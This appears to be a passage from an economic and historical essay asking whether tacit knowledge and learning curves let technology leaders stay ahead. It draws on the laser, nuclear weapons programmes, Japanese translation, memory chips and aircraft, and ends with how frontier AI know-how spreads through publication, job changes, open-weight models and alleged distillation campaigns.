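The study is good evidence that the documents available in 1971 weren't enough, but it doesn't show that better ones would have failed. Collins thought the early articles were mainly claims of priority. The study was also small, and a laboratory that could phone an expert had little reason to keep trying with the papers alone.

Any protection that tacit knowledge gave the Canadians was brief. They first ran their laser in early 1968 and kept it classified for two years. Some British laboratories had their own within 18 months of the announcement, so secrecy seems to have protected the Canadians for longer than tacit knowledge did. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, which suggests that a capable rival might have invented the laser without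 any help. By the time Collins published his study, Canadian firms were selling the laser, so a laboratory that only needed to use one didn't have to learn how to build it.

### Could the world forget how to build a nuclear bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons designers stopped working for long enough, perhaps two generations, much of their skill would be lost. The physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it. The article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the history of the first bomb, interviews with designers and the spread of the bomb to other countries.

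The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States designed the first atomic bomb, expected the design to be fairly easy once they had the nuclear material. An early plan had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Many of the unexpected problems were practical, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles. But the physicists also lacked some ordinary factual knowledge. For example, they had to abandon one design after discovering that plutonium from reactors emitted far more stray neutrons than expected.

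MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still thought a prediction was pretty good if it came within 25% of a bomb's actual explosive power. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust the programs. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. By one estimate, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

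The designers had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, because they developed it through nuclear tests and many of them opposed a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that the minority who supported a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge was important. The laboratories' computer specialists didn't deny it either, though they might have been expected to favour the programs.

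If documents were enough, a country with a detailed description of a working bomb should have been able to copy it much faster than the United States had invented it. The record suggests otherwise:

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years taken | Close contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
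| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No sign of it |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, said that it still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they helped write a manual from memory. But each had seen only part of the work. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode, and the British team never found a way to stop its explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so it filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

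These times make tacit knowledge look more important than it is, because a bomb programme needs much more than skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site among the other requirements. The Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry in a country devastated by war, and Britain had fewer resources than the United States for producing nuclear material. Perfect instructions would have saved both countries some time, though nobody knows how much.

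The same record also counts against the idea that tacit knowledge gives lasting protection. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without extensive contact with earlier designers, and every foreign programme's first test seems to have worked. The second American laboratory, Livermore, did worse despite having access to the documents at Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one did not destroy the tower that held the bomb. Livermore was deliberately trying something new, which suggests a follower can avoid a lot of trouble by sticking to an approach it knows will work.

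So losing the skill would probably delay a country by years but not stop it from building a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi held a fairly similar view. They expected reinvention to be hard but possible, and conceded in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Anyone starting again would also know that a bomb was possible and could draw on skills from civil nuclear power.

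American laboratories faced a milder version of the problem after the United States stopped explosive tests in 1992. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the designers, described them training successors to look after weapons that they couldn't test. The training became longer and more formal, and the laboratories codified more of what the designers knew. It is still a matter of dispute whether simulations and smaller experiments can develop the same judgement as real tests, as Gusterson noted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*

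### Japan's technical books

In the late nineteenth century, Japan codified foreign technical knowledge on a much larger scale. Juhász and colleagues used library catalogues to count technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. There were 71 in Arabic and not many more in Japanese.

Translators had trouble because Japanese had no words for many of the new machines. The government set up an institute to produce dictionaries, and its translators built new terms from familiar Chinese characters, such as *denshin* for the telegraph, from the characters for "electric" and "message". The government also paid for much of the translation, and at least 74% of the identifiable translators were its employees. Japan had translated only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 it had translated 608. By 1890 there were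 more technical books in Japanese, including original works, than in any language except English and French.

Japanese industry began to grow rapidly at about the same time. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60% by 1896. Japan had opened to trade 25 years before this share began to rise, so trade alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

To test whether the books had helped, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry could gain from British technology by measuring how closely the wording of its technical manuals resembled that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals scored high because, like the patents, they were full of spinning machines and steam engines, while charcoal manuals scored low. They then compared these scores with the growth of each industry's exports from 1880 to 1910.

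Japanese industries that had more to gain grew faster. Industries that scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on this measure had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. Over ten years, exports growing at 5% a year increase by 63%, while exports growing at 17% almost quintuple. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the country had built up its stock of books. Other regions did not show it on average, but those that spoke one of the four main technical languages showed a weaker version.

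This is fairly strong evidence that codification helps followers, since few other explanations would fit the timing, the industries and the differences between countries. But it doesn't show that books were enough. Japan also sent students abroad and hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who supplied more than 9,500 person-years of training. One purchasing agent advised buying a "live machine", meaning an instructor, with each actual machine. Primary school enrolment was also rising quickly, so more people could read the books.

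Japan's hiring of foreigners peaked by about 1875, several years before manufactured exports took off. The instructors may have achieved little until there were books in Japanese, or they may have trained the engineers who later used the books. Juhász and colleagues don't claim to have distinguished between these explanations, and they describe access to technical knowledge as possibly necessary but not sufficient for industrialisation.

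The Japanese evidence is also about old technology. The patents were at least 28 years old when the period of export growth began, which gave authors plenty of time to work out what mattered and explain it. The books helped Japan reach a level that Britain had passed long before, which is much easier than matching a leader's newest work.

### When tacit knowledge gives a lasting lead

A rival that hires an expert gets the expert's skill but needs time to spread it among its own staff. Suppose each expert can train one newcomer at a time. If training takes a year, a rival that hires one expert will have 32 after five years. If training takes ten years, as it may for a weapons designer, the rival will still have one expert and a half-trained apprentice. The rival may also have to hire several people to get the whole skill, as Britain found when its former Los Alamos staff turned out to have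 gaps in their knowledge.

The rival can also learn by practising, and how long this takes depends mostly on how much time and equipment it loses with each failure. A laser builder could file down a new pair of electrodes and try again. A bomb designer might wait months for a test, which would then destroy the bomb and most of the instruments near it.

Tools can replace some of the practice. Japanese mills taught spinning from translated catalogues and instructions written by the British firm that made the machines. But Iraq bought a lot of equipment for its nuclear programme before 1991 and still needed time to learn how to operate it.

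Even if all of this takes years, the rival will eventually catch up with a leader that stands still. A basic fission bomb was still a terrible weapon when China first tested one in 1964, 19 years after the United States. A leader that keeps developing new skills is harder to catch, but tacit knowledge, like other obstacles to copying, will keep increasing the lag only if each new skill is harder to pass on than the last.

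Tacit knowledge should give a substantial and lasting lead when few people have it, they stay with their employer, practice is slow, and the frontier keeps moving. Engines for stealth fighters come close to meeting all these conditions. The TEA laser didn't, because anyone with a few thousand pounds could practise and the Canadian laboratory received visitors from all over the world. American bomb designers were few, and practice was slow, but a rival didn't need their latest designs to have a usable weapon. In AI, the lead from tacit knowledge depends largely on how often researchers change employers and how quickly they can run experiments.

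A leader that depends on a few experts is also vulnerable, because those experts may retire and the leader can't expand faster than they can train new people. It can reduce both problems by writing down as much of their knowledge as possible, as the weapons laboratories did, but this gives spies more to steal.

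## Learning curves: does experience keep the leader ahead?

Companies usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. A learning curve shows unit cost falling regularly as cumulative output grows. The leader in a new technology has usually made the most, so it should have the lowest costs. It can then charge less, sell more and gain still more experience. Rivals could therefore fall behind even if they had read all of the leader's technical documents.

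The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in a 1936 study of aircraft production costs. Wright's law is

C(Q) = C(1) · Q^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units made so far, C(Q) is the cost of the latest one, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With a 20% learning rate, this factor is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the 100th unit costs $100, the 200th then costs $80 and the 400th costs $64. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 20% as a typical value.

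Suppose two firms both learn at this rate, and the leader has made four times as many units as the follower. The leader is two doublings ahead, so its costs are 36% lower than the follower's.

This assumes that each firm learns only from its own production. But a firm's learning can also benefit other firms, which economists call a spillover. Suppose each firm learns a third as much from the other's units as from its own, and count the follower's output as one unit and the leader's as four. The leader's experience is then 4 + 1/3 and the follower's is 1 + 4/3. The leader has about 1.86 times the follower's experience instead of four times, and its costs are only about 18% lower.

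The spillover also shortens the calendar lag without removing it, as copying did in the earlier model. If both firms double their cumulative output every year, a fourfold difference in that output puts the leader two years ahead. With the spillover, the follower always has as much experience as the leader had about 11 months earlier.

If the two firms instead produce at the same rate from now on, the leader's cost advantage shrinks. Once each has made another five units, the leader has made nine and the follower six, and the leader's costs are only 12% lower, even without spillover. To keep that advantage from shrinking, the leader has to keep outproducing the follower.

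### What memory-chip makers learned from each other

The spillover of one third comes from Irwin and Klenow (1994), *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They studied seven generations of a common type of computer memory chip, using the quarterly shipments of 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. Experience can reduce the share of defective chips from as much as 90% early in a chip's life to below 10%.

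Irwin and Klenow estimated an average learning rate of 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from making another chip itself as from a rival making one. But a firm's rivals together had typically made more than three times as many chips as it had, so it gained more experience from their production than from its own. If other firms in the example had made another 15 units between them, the leader's costs would be only about 7% lower than the follower's.

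Foreign rivals' production helped a firm about as much as domestic rivals' did. For six of the eight kinds of chip they tested, Irwin and Klenow could reject the belief, common among Americans at the time, that Japanese companies learned from American ones but American companies learned nothing in return. They also found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster. They couldn't tell how the knowledge spread, but it may have been through joint ventures, engineers changing employers, or conversations between engineers at different companies.

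These estimates are good but not very precise. The researchers had no data on what each company spent, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares by making assumptions about how the companies competed and how buyers responded to prices. Under other plausible assumptions about buyers, the spillover ranges from about a fifth to two fifths. When they allowed costs to fall over time for reasons other than experience, the average learning rate hardly changed, but the rate for one generation dropped to 1% and the rate for the next rose to 32%. The average is therefore more reliable than the figure for any single generation.

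The effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of time, because cumulative output always grows and technology usually improves for other reasons too. A learning rate of 28% for chips was popular for years, but it was based on a comparison of average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975 that controlled for nothing else. Some researchers have fitted cost data with time or the current rate of production instead of cumulative output.

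Newer estimates tend to be lower. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) reported preliminary estimates in which learning from experience was weaker than commonly believed and a significant part of it crossed borders. For electric-car batteries, *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimated a learning rate of about 7.5% after accounting for industry-wide technical progress, economies of scale and input costs. At that rate, the leader with four times the follower's output would have costs 14% lower without spillovers and 7% lower with a spillover of one third.

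A company may not learn much just by producing more. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on raising yields and cutting costs, rather than to simply making more chips. A follower that puts more effort into learning could therefore learn more from each unit it makes than the leader does.

### New generations and forgetting

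Experience with one generation of memory chips usually helped very little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable benefit in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies entered successfully and five left. Only four of the 32 companies made all seven generations. Each generation lasted three to five years, so a company that dominated one had only a short time to benefit from it.

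Companies can also lose experience while still making the same product, as the economist Lanier Benkard showed in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. After Lockheed slowed production in the mid-1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft rose, although Wright's law predicts that it would keep falling. Workers leave or move to other jobs, and those who stay get out of practice. Benkard also found that experience with one version of the aircraft only partly carried over to the next.

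He estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month. Suppose a leader and a follower both forget at that rate and now produce the same number of aircraft. The difference between their stocks of experience would shrink to 61% of its original size after a year and to 9% after five years. By then, nearly all of the advantage from starting first would be gone, even if the follower had learned nothing from the leader.

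### Why complex designs improve more slowly

McNerney and colleagues propose a model to explain why costs follow Wright's law, and it links the speed of learning to complexity. In the model, a technology consists of many components, each with its own cost. An engineer picks one at random and tries a new version, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of the affected components falls.

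Suppose first that the components are independent, and that the cost of a new version is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. Half of all new versions improve on a current version that costs 0.5, but only one in ten improves on a version that costs 0.1. Each improvement halves the cost on average, which makes the next improvement twice as hard to find. The cost after t attempts averages 1/(1 + t), so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves it.

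Now suppose that each change affects three components. A version that makes the first component much cheaper may make the other two more expensive, and the engineer then has to reject it. As costs fall, it gets harder and harder to find a change that works for all three together. If each change affects d components, including the one the engineer picked, costs in the long run are proportional to

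t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. In the example it equals one, and the formula then gives these results:

| Components affected by each change | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost advantage of a leader with four times the follower's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 75% |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many | 37% |
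| 6 | 11% | 64 times as many | 21% |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many | 13% |

The model therefore predicts that complexity slows the leader down and shrinks the capability advantage it gets from greater experience. When each change affects ten components, the leader's extra attempts have brought so few improvements that a follower with a quarter of the experience has costs nearly as low. But complexity doesn't shorten the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, because it still has to make three more attempts for every one it has already made.

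The lag would still grow if complexity also stopped the follower from copying the leader's design, as it did in Rivkin's simulations. McNerney and colleagues don't model copying, so each company in their model has to find its own improvements.

The number of components in a design doesn't affect its long-run rate of improvement, although a design with more of them takes longer to reach that rate. An aircraft with 300,000 parts could eventually improve as quickly as one with 300, provided that changing any part affected equally few others. A single part that is connected to many others can be a bigger obstacle. Engineers can make a part cheaper by changing it directly or by changing something else that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast the part improves. If even the easiest route involves many other parts, the part becomes a bottleneck and eventually determines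 how fast the whole technology improves.

When a technology has a bottleneck, its cost hardly changes for a long time, then drops sharply when somebody improves the bottleneck. Two companies with the same experience can therefore have very different costs because only one has had its breakthrough, and a follower could overtake the leader by having one first. A leader that makes more attempts would still be more likely to get there first.

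These results come entirely from mathematics and simulation, in which engineers try changes at random. Real engineers can often predict which changes will clash, so they would waste fewer attempts than the table implies. But a change that affects more things would still be harder to get right, which is the basic reason for slower progress.

### When a leader pulls away

A cost advantage leads to lasting dominance only if it helps the leader win the next sale. *The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models firms whose unit costs fall as their accumulated output grows, and examines what happens when one firm's learning spills over to another. In models of this kind, newcomers face a high barrier if established firms keep their learning to themselves, but the barrier is much lower if that learning spreads. Learning can create a natural monopoly, because a single firm that makes everything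 learns the most and has the lowest costs. But a firm whose costs rise steeply when it expands quickly can't serve the whole market, which leaves room for others.

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, studied when a lead in sales helps a firm win more sales. In their model, two firms sell slightly different products to a series of buyers, one at a time, and neither firm knows exactly what the next buyer will want. Each sale gives the winner experience that lowers its costs. If the firms care either very little or a great deal about future profits, the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale, and its chances rise as its lead grows.

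Dominance isn't inevitable, because although the leader can afford to charge less, the follower may have more to gain from a sale. Cabral and Riordan looked at a case in which a firm learns everything it can from its first two sales. A leader with two sales has nothing left to learn, while its rival can still lower its costs by making the next sale. They found examples in which the leader was no more likely than the follower to win that sale.

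They also showed that when each sale does extend the leader's advantage, both firms would be better off if neither could learn, because each gives up profits to win early sales and stop the other from getting ahead. Society, however, benefits from the learning. If firms can avoid fixed costs by leaving the market, the leader has a further reason to charge very little, because doing so may drive the follower out. A lead can therefore leave only one firm in the market even if the leader has no decisive new technology.

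The aircraft industry has the early losses that these models predict. In a later paper, Benkard notes that manufacturers spend billions to enter the market, then have to sell new aircraft for less than it costs to build them while they work down their learning curves. A follower that can't borrow enough to get through this period may have to give up, even if its costs would eventually have matched the leader's.

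*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) found that forgetting can help a leader stay ahead, even though it also erodes the leader's head start. In the paper's model, a firm that stops winning sales loses know-how, which raises its costs. A leader may therefore cut its prices aggressively to take sales from its rival, so that the rival stops learning and starts to forget. Depending on the speeds of learning and forgetting, the leader can end up with anything from a modest lead to complete dominance. Even the same speeds can lead to different outcomes, depending on how each firm expects the other to behave.

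Forgetting erases a head start if both firms keep producing at similar rates, but it can entrench a leader that makes most of the sales. To stay ahead, the leader must also keep most of its experience inside the company and be able to apply it to the next product. Memory-chip makers kept most of what they learned from each chip to themselves, but little of it usually helped with the next generation. Japanese companies displaced the American companies that had once dominated the industry, despite the Americans' greater experience.

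### What counts as experience in AI

Wright's formula predicts cost from cumulative output, which is hard to define for an AI developer. An aircraft maker can count aircraft, but an AI developer makes only a few frontier models, and each differs from the last. Running a finished model for customers is closer to ordinary production, though a developer could answer a billion questions very cheaply without learning how to train a better model.

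The number of experiments is probably the best measure of research experience. McNerney and colleagues count attempts at improvement, not units sold, and an AI developer tests many designs and training methods before it commits to a large run. The number of experiments depends heavily on compute, so a follower with more chips could gain experience faster than the leader. If AI is becoming more complex in McNerney and colleagues' sense, each additional experiment also brings less progress for every developer, including the leader.

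Practice in running clusters, the large groups of chips that train a model, looks most like the experience of memory-chip makers. If each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, a developer using 50,000 chips will have a failure about every hour. It has to learn to detect failures, save the model's progress and restart quickly. A company that has already done several large runs could have a real advantage in this, but the gains are limited. A developer that already gets useful work from 90% of its computing time can get at most 11% more useful work from the same chips, however much it practises.

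Usage data may also help a leader stay ahead. A developer with many customers sees what people ask for, which answers they reject and where the model fails, and it can use this in post-training and to decide what to fix next. More users would then mean a better model, which would attract more users. Cabral and Riordan's model has a similar cycle, but in it experience lowers costs instead of improving the product.

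The benefit of having more users is probably small for common problems and much larger for rare ones. Suppose the leader handles ten million conversations a day and the follower one million. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, the leader sees it ten times a day and the follower once, which is enough for both to find and fix it. If it occurs once in a billion, the leader sees it after about 100 days on average, but the follower needs nearly three years. The leader's advantage may matter most in uses where a rare mistake does serious harm.

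But developers can't use all the data that passes through their systems. Customers may refuse to let a developer train on their data, and many businesses do. A developer that publishes an open-weight model usually learns nothing from the copies other people run on their own machines. A follower can also attract users by charging less or giving its model away, and people who use several models provide data to several companies. Old data also loses value, because records of mistakes the current model no longer makes do little to help improve it.

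A developer's lead depends more on how much of its experience carries over to the next generation of models than on how much it has accumulated. AI developers can reuse code for preparing data, tests for finding faults and routines for restarting a broken run, so they probably keep more of their experience than memory-chip makers did. But a change in method can make some of it obsolete. When post-training began to supply a growing share of the improvement in 2025, years of practice with ever larger pre-training runs presumably became less of an advantage. The next change could also help a newcomer, or it could favour the leader if the new method depends on having many users.

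Even a large cost advantage may not keep a follower from matching the leader's model. In the example with spillovers, the follower pays about 22% more than the leader for the same thing. That gap could ruin a company selling memory chips, which buyers choose mainly on price, but an AI developer can pay the extra for a long time if its investors care more about reaching the frontier than about this year's profits.

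No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have estimated how much an AI developer learns from its own experience and how much from its rivals'. The cost of matching a given AI capability has fallen quickly, but experience, published research, better chips and copying all contributed to that fall. To separate their effects, a researcher would need each developer's costs and a record of its experiments and training runs. Irwin and Klenow got every chipmaker's quarterly shipments from a consulting firm, but AI developers keep most of the equivalent figures private.

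## How frontier AI know-how reaches rivals, and what does not

AI developers keep their costs and experiments private, but this protects a lead only if rivals need the information. nanoGPT, a free program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses about 600 lines of code to train a small language model whose design is closely related to that of today's frontier models. If building a frontier model only requires using this method on more chips, frontier AI isn't complex in a way that hinders copying, and the second premise of the argument for a persistent lead is false.

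### Is frontier AI complex?

The main methods for building frontier AI models are public. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, in 2017. Later papers showed that these models improve predictably with more data and compute. Developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems, and that idea is also public.

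Rivals have reproduced some breakthroughs quickly. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem before answering. Within months of its release, several other developers released reasoning models, sometimes using several times less training compute.

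The stages of training also seem fairly separable. DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train several Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had built. The largest scored 72.6% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. If reasoning depended closely on every earlier training decision, R1's answers should have helped a model pre-trained by another company much less.

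But 600 lines of code leave out most of the work. A frontier developer has to decide which data to include and in what proportions, how to spread a training run over tens of thousands of chips, which problems the model should practise on and how to score its answers. These decisions interact, sometimes in ways that surprise specialists. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes many cases in which training on another model's outputs unexpectedly made a model worse. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best model to learn from is often a smaller, surprising one rather than the strongest.

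Small experiments can also mislead developers about what will work in a full-scale training run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that some techniques that help large models do little for small ones or even make them worse. This may be why AI companies use more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that can copy from the leaders, use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

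On balance, frontier AI looks moderately complex, but it tolerates mistakes better than most of the complex technologies in earlier sections. A poor choice of data usually makes a model somewhat worse instead of stopping it from working. The developer can often compensate by using more compute, whereas an engine maker can't compensate for a bad coating by using more metal.

Much of the knowledge is in published papers, including detailed descriptions of network designs and training algorithms. The papers usually leave out the exact mixture of data, the practice problems and the failed experiments. Most of this is secret rather than tacit, because it is recorded in company files and an employee who leaves will remember the main points. Judging which results from small experiments will hold up in a large training run is closer to a tacit skill. Researchers develop it by running experiments,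 which often take only days, so with enough chips they can learn faster than an engine maker or a bomb designer.

### What leaders publish and what their products give away

Leading developers used to publish much more about their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, described its design and listed its main sources of data. OpenAI left all of this out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

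Chinese developers still publish a lot about their methods, so some knowledge now flows from followers to leaders. DeepSeek, for example, has published techniques for using memory more efficiently and for doing reinforcement learning with less compute. A leader can apply these techniques with more compute than DeepSeek has.

Secrecy also can't hide that a new approach works. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with an advance, then its rivals identify the main ideas, reverse-engineer them and close the gap.

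DeepSeek's R1, the best-known example, came out in January 2025, four months after the first version of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had not published o1's training method and hid its full reasoning from users. According to its paper on R1, DeepSeek had its existing model, V3, attempt maths and programming problems whose answers software could check. One version had no worked examples of reasoning to imitate, yet its score on problems from the AIME, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71% during training.

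Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek knew the approach could work, and it already had a strong model to build on and a team that could run large experiments. R1 is therefore good evidence that an advance can spread quickly among capable developers, but it doesn't show that a newcomer could have done the same.

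### People who change employers

Researchers can take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs or start a company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

xAI, now known as SpaceXAI, shows how quickly a late entrant can catch up if it has both experienced staff and a lot of money. In 2024 it installed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a site in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, scored close to the best models on many tests. The company was then less than two years old, while OpenAI had been working on AI for nine years.

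Some of this was probably due to heavy use of compute. Epoch AI suspects that xAI used compute inefficiently to build Grok 3 and its successor, Grok 4. If so, xAI was still behind in know-how but had enough chips to make up for it.

Job changes don't always help the follower, because leaders can hire too and usually pay more. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore spread knowledge more easily among American companies than from them to Chinese ones. This makes it hard for any one American company to keep a secret, but may help the United States as a whole stay ahead.

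### Open-weight models

A developer that starts from an open-weight model can skip pre-training. It can also train its own model on the open model's outputs, without needing a rival's permission to make millions of requests. Even American developers use Chinese models this way. Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

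Open-weight models from Chinese companies are also popular. In July 2026 they held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter isn't representative of the whole market, because most people who use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, don't go through it.

Open-weight releases depend on companies that may change their minds. Meta argued for open models in 2024, then reportedly prepared to keep its next generation closed, and later said it would eventually release open versions. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed models, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. If the best open-weight developers stopped publishing, followers could keep the weights they already had, but those would become less useful as the frontier advanced.

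### What the distillation campaigns involved

Distillation helps most at the start of post-training, when a developer trains its model on worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. The most useful examples include the teacher model's full reasoning, not just its final answers, so American companies now often hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. A year later, it accused DeepSeek of doing so in a memo to a congressional committee, according to *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026). The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4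 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger campaigns. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days to DeepSeek, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the earlier report.

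These numbers probably overstate how much of Claude's output went into training. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, which leaves open how many it used.

The US government went further that month, when the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation and called it "the critical core" of their development (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

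Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. Its commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless and a double standard, while Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also argued that developers worldwide, including American ones, use distillation to learn from one another's models, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for China's state-run Global Times.

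DeepSeek hadn't publicly answered OpenAI's memo when Liu wrote about it. But in 2025 its researchers had told the reviewers of their Nature paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages they used to train the underlying model may have contained AI-generated text.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests caution about the strongest claims of data extraction. The security agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 model to train K3, which came out on 15 July 2026. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, because Fable 5 became public on 1 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 had in fact launched on 9 June, but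 even five weeks is a short time to collect data and use it in a finished model. Lambert thinks that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 for some late training, and could have learned from older Claude models long before.

The agencies' account of R1 has a similar problem. Most of the American models they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 came out after the original R1, so they can't explain how it caught up with o1. The oldest Claude model on the list came out a month after R1, and OpenAI released GPT-5, which is also listed, in August 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, or DeepSeek may have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are on the list and were available earlier.

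The amount of data could still have made a difference in other cases. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. In an example from Epoch AI, about four billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

But a company that has the data still has a lot to do. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the follower has to generate those attempts on its own chips. Lambert describes the worked examples as the start of a long process, and thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning contributes more to the final result. He helps build open-weight models and has used synthetic data extensively, so he may be more sympathetic to distillation than Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping it and cites it as a reason for tighter export controls.

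Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but doesn't remove it. This seems more plausible than either the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development or the suggestion that it hardly matters. Smaller models also retain less of the original model's ability. DeepSeek's R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from it scored 33.8%.

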